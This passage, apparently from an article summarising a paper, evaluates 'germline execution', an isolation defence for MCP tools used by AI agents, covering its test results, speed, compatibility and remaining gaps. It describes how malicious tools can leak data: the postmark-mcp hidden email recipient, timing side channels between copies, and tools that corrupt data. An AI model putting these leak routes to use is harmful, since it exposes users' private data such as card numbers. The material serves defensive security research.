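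These results are encouraging but not independent. Aun and colleagues designed the defence, wrote the 52 releases and built the program that generated the 91 variants. They also built the weaker protections in the first test, but used Meta's own code to test MCPGuard. The theorem is better evidence than the zeros because it covers hidden code the researchers did not think of. The tests mainly check whether the prototype implements the theorem's assumptions correctly, and attackers with no stake in the result might find a mistake the researchers missed.

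### Speed and compatibility

In the speed tests, calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which was two to 28 times as fast as restarting the tool for every call. The copies run one after another, so calls that need several take longer. One call that needed three copies took 97 milliseconds, about the same as a restart. However, 31 of the 33 calls in an ordinary test session needed only one copy, and the delay hardly matters to an agent that spends seconds waiting for its model.

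The researchers also made 780 calls to four unmodified official MCP servers, which tell the time, fetch web pages, query databases and use git. Every result except the current time matched the unprotected server's. The median time per call rose from 1.2–18.4 milliseconds to 39.0–110.3 milliseconds, depending on the tool.

This test probably overstates how many tools would work without changes. The prototype does not let copies write to any local file, and the three git tools in the test only show a project's history or changes. Tools such as `git_add` and `write_file` have to write to local files, so they would presumably need a different arrangement. Tools that keep state in memory also lose it after each call unless their developers change them to use the broker's slots.

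### What isolation leaves open

The theorem covers the content, number and order of requests, but not their timing. When copies ran in parallel, one could signal to another through timing at up to 47.7 bits per second. Running them one after another reduced this to at most 0.61 bits per second. At that rate, a 16-digit card number, which contains about 53 bits, would leak in about a minute and a half.

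Germline execution also does not prevent corruption. A tool could ask a permitted accounting service to delete an invoice, or return a false total to the agent. Neither action requires forbidden data, so both are consistent with the theorem. Preventing them requires other measures, such as using a database account without permission to delete, or having a person approve the call.

Some leaks are possible for the same reason. Under germline execution, the broker would probably have delivered postmark-mcp's requests, because the mail service was cleared to receive every email and the hidden recipient was just an instruction to that service. To stop the theft, the broker would also have to compare the recipients in each request with those in the agent's call.

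Protection is weaker for remote tools because the broker cannot copy a process that runs on someone else's computer. It therefore has to label every reply as if it contained everything the remote server is cleared to receive. In one test, this labeling stopped a remote tool from leaking data it had kept from an earlier call. But it also blocked all three public posts an agent tried to make through an honest remote tool, while labels based on the current call would have allowed two.
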